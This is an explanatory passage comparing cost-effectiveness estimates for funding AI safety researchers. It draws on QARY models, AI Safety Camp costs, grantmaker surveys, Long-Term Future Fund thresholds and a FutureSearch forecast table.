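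The modellers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and said that most came from a moment's thought followed by adjustments. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the ten came from, but seems to have received no answer.

They also tested the less contentious inputs, such as labour costs and job prospects, and found the results surprisingly stable, meaning that most changes moved a result by less than half an order of magnitude, or about a factor of three. The break-even ratios in the earlier cost examples run from 24% to 100%, a factor of about four. A result that is stable by this standard could therefore still leave a funder unsure which form of research to pay for.

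Another result gives funders reason to be cautious about using these numbers as a ranking. The center estimated that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, about 170 times the figure for the scientist. Several hundred people attended, at a cost of around $15 each, and the center assumed that each would shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. In these estimates, a tiny effect that nobody has measured, multiplied by enough people, easily exceeds the effect of a year of a very good scientist's work. The center didn't conclude that funders should pay only for such events, since nobody can spend millions of dollars on them.

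The discount has little effect on the choice between independent and institutional research. If a grantee can start immediately but a nonprofit takes six months to fill a post, the employee's year of work is worth about 11% less than the grantee's. The discount matters far more when a funder compares paying researchers now with training new ones.

### The price of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimated that each new researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 the more likely range. They based this on about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000.

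The result depends mostly on how many participants become alignment researchers because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5% to 10%. Their survey gives a lower figure, 1.6%, if you assume that the camp changed nothing for anyone who didn't reply, because only 4 of the 249 participants credited it with getting them into alignment. At that rate, each new researcher costs about $37,000 to $187,000. Arb's directors had attended the camp, and they and the organizers could comment on the report before it came out.

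Holton and Yagudin also calculated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that it paid about $80,000 to support a researcher for a year. They tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher through the camp, for around $40,000, did slightly more good than funding a typical existing project. They hadn't assessed the quality of anyone's research, and they said the conclusion depended on whether the field was short of people or of money.

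After a reader pointed out the center's models, the evaluator tried converting the estimate into QARYs. A new researcher who costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work yields 10 / 0.03 = 333 QARYs per million dollars, twice the figure for the center's scientist.

A reply objected that some of the camp's alumni become engineers, whose work the center counts at a tenth of a scientist's. It added that at a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career at average ability is worth only five years of present work, so nobody of average ability can contribute ten discounted years. The evaluator accepted the discount for the sake of the calculation, reduced the ten years to 4.5, assumed that half of the alumni became scientists, and ignored the engineers. The new figure was about 75. A three-year delay before the alumni start work would halve it again, bringing the total reduction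 to almost 90% without any new information about the camp.

Neither side in that exchange mentioned that the $30,000 pays for the camp but not for the ten years of research that follow. If one funder paid for both, at $80,000 per year of research, it would spend $830,000 on ten researcher-years, or about 12 researcher-years per million dollars before any discount. Supporting an existing researcher at $80,000 a year gives 12.5. Almost all of the camp's advantage came from somebody else paying the salaries. Holton and Yagudin do allow for this in their report, writing that research by new people is "free" to the original funder only if governments or companies pay for it.

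The camp's 333 also isn't comparable with the center's 170, because the center's figure includes a factor of 100 for its scientist's ability and relevance, while the camp's figure assumes researchers who are average in both. Without that factor, the center's figure would be 1.7 QARYs per million dollars.

### What grantmakers would pay

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers with experience in alignment, especially in grantmaking, how much they valued different things relative to one another. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) is based on 50 of the 61 responses he received. He excluded the other 11 people, most of whom had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

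Respondents valued several things in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. One was $1 million controlled by a smart grantmaker who shared their values. The median answer was eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander sometimes rounded this to $100,000, but warned that the answers varied widely and that there were reasons not to trust the median.

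The $125,000 figure is the amount of grant money that respondents considered as good as one more researcher, not the cost of a researcher or the value of a year's work. It therefore depends on what they thought the money would otherwise achieve. Someone who believes grantmakers have run out of good projects should name a high amount even for a mediocre researcher.

It also isn't clear how long the researcher was supposed to work. Readers asked whether some of the items meant a year or a whole career. If respondents assumed one year, $125,000 is a little more than a typical independent researcher's stipend, but over ten years it comes to $12,500 a year, far too little to live on in Berkeley.

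A commenter from MATS said that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which would suggest that expanding MATS is good value. Another reader pointed out that the last person admitted is usually worse than the typical graduate the survey asked about, and that others have paid for much of that person's earlier training. The MATS commenter thought that the last person might be worth less than 80% of a typical one if everyone could be ranked. In practice, mentors want different things and rarely compete for the same applicants.

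Another reader calculated from the medians that respondents valued an extraordinary technical researcher at one and two-thirds times a new organization. This is the survey's closest comparison of people with organizations, but it doesn't clearly support funding individuals. The question didn't specify whether the researcher would work alone, and the MATS commenter thought that people who fit the description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more.

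### How fund managers decide

The Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants by score rather than by any of these units. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives that threshold as 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. The increase to 2.5 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

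A donor can't use these scores to work out how much more one grant is worth than another. The managers were mainly trying to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and they didn't score it precisely when the answer was obvious. A grant with a 4 isn't twice as good as a grant with a 2. Comparing the average scores of independents and organizations might show which group the managers preferred, but not which yields more per dollar.

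Managers made explicit calculations for only a minority of individual grants. But one manager had done rough calculations for whole classes of grants, including grants to independent researchers, and then applied rules of thumb to individual cases. The fund doesn't seem to have published the calculation for independent researchers, though it might have been very useful to other donors.

The fund published fictional examples, which two managers based on real applications, to show donors what more money would buy. With only $100,000 to spend in six months, it would pay for four months of a senior contractor's time at a leading safety organization ($40,000) and a year of independent research by a highly recommended computer scientist in a cheap area ($55,000). With $7.5 million, it could also support a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000 for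 a year). With $10 million, it could add a junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000 for six months). Independent and institutional work appear at both ends of the list. The managers seem to have cared much more about who the applicants were than where they would work, though according to the post, the order may not match any one manager's views.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a later list of this kind, covering grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. It includes $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models, and $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. The independent researcher costs $120,000 a year and the student about $58,000. If both grants were near the threshold because they offered about the same value per dollar, the fund's managers must have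 valued a year of the independent researcher's work about twice as highly as a year of the student's.

That's far from the center's model, in which a scientist's year is worth 48 times a student's. Two fictionalized grants are weak evidence, and the fund would have considered the particular people and projects. But a manager who believed in a ratio near 48 would probably not have treated the PhD as a close decision.

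### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell evaluates global health charities and publishes its spreadsheets so donors can check the numbers and substitute their own. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone did this for AI safety, and his short answer was no.

Michael Dickens thought nobody could estimate an organization's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. In his view, a rough estimate was possible, but it would need made-up inputs that readers would disagree about, and small changes to them would alter the result completely. He still thought people should make more such estimates, and offered to do some for a fee.

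Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, pointed to how quickly the field changes. GiveWell can use a study that took eight years to complete, while a line of alignment research may gain and lose popularity within two or three. She also thought few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving in response to the estimates. Comparing AI safety with global health also depends on philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

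Others were more concerned about incentives. Austin Chen of Manifund said few people could do this kind of analysis well, and those who could would need thick skin to publish criticism in a field where everyone knows each other. The largest funders had little reason to publish their own analyses, since they would get their money anyway and publishing exposed them to criticism. Longview Philanthropy does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, according to one of its advisers, but donors who give less don't have access to that advice.

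Some of these objections don't apply to the choice between independents and organizations. A funder who wants alignment research done needs only the ratio of output to cost for each. How much future people count and how much the research lowers the risk of extinction don't matter here, because they would affect both options equally. In a similar spirit, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested that it might be productive to state a set of assumptions and then ask what an extra million dollars would do if they were true, though he thought a single estimate for everyone was doomed.

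Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, shows how imprecise estimates become when they extend all the way to extinction risk. He wrote it some years before posting it in July 2026. He assumed that the AI safety community consisted of 300 to 10,000 people who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, had worked in it for three to seven years on average, and had together reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. Reducing the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point would then cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. This nearly 700-fold range is too wide to help a funder tell whether an independent researcher is worth half as much as an employee.

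Sempere preferred to count intermediate results, such as quality-adjusted papers, and to check whether a project was obviously better or worse than another that needed money. He advised against using the Long-Term Future Fund's decisions as a benchmark, partly because its managers spent only about an hour on each grant.

### Videos, databases and forecasts

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen describe *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) as early work on a GiveWell for AI safety. It covers videos because their costs and audiences are easier to find than the results of technical research. Abramovitch multiplied the minutes watched by weights for the audience, the clarity of the message and his agreement with it, then divided by the cost.

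Trazzi, whose own channels were in the comparison, objected that the viewing figures for his short videos were wrong by a factor of ten and that he had spent $8,000 of a grant, not $24,000. Correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389 without any change to the weights. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data but defended the $24,000 figure because he had deliberately counted weeks that Trazzi worked unpaid. Otherwise, he said, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. The same question arises with independent researchers who live on savings while working between grants, because their research in those months costs funders nothing but still takes their time.

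Abramovitch planned to extend the method to fellowships, policy work and research papers. In April 2026, Chen said that Manifund was not preparing any other pieces of this kind. He hoped that grantmaking.ai, a new project he was advising, would find people to do them.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes the platform as a public database of organizations, projects and independent researchers that need money. Experienced reviewers publish their favourites with reasons, and anyone can comment. A $1 million trial round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, individuals could apply without a legal entity. Manifund lists some of the resulting offers, including $15,000 to formalize mathematical safety research and $35,000 for a project on training models from people's preferences.

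The database could make it easier to find independent researchers whom larger funders overlook, and its public reviews would let people check later whether the reviewers were right. It doesn't estimate value per dollar. Brooks acknowledges that applicants might try to game the platform and that public criticism could hurt people.

FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, published in August 2026, is the closest thing so far to a side-by-side estimate. FutureSearch ran its AI forecaster on 18 open funding proposals to estimate the chance that outsiders would visibly rely on each project's new work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. Two of the proposals came from individuals, Abram Demski and Thane Ruthenis. The table compares them with four research organizations and AI Safety Camp, whose outcomes were also about other people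 using the work. The last two columns come from dividing FutureSearch's figures.

| Proposal | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Points gained per $100,000, full request | Points gained per $100,000, partial grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demski | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 | 12 |
| Ruthenis | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 6.5 | 16 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 4.3 | 7 |
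| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 | 5 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Transluce | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 | 20 |

The two individuals gain more per dollar than any of the four research organizations. But AI Safety Camp, which is also an organization, gains more than either individual, and it asked for the least money. The size of the request seems to matter more than whether an individual or an organization made it. The first $50,000 or $100,000 usually raises the chance more per dollar than the rest does, so small proposals have an advantage.

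The outcomes also differ in difficulty and value. Ruthenis needs one recognized safety group to adopt his work and Demski needs two, while Transluce needs two AI companies or government institutes to document its tools in official tests of their models. FutureSearch warns that its table doesn't rank the projects by worth. FutureSearch also had a commercial reason to show that its forecasting tool was useful. Nobody will know how accurate the forecasts were until the end of 2028.

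Donors who would rather rely on an evaluator will also have to wait. For 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight organizations that recommend or make grants to reduce catastrophic risks, to find out which ones donors could trust. Only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready to be evaluated. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to judge.
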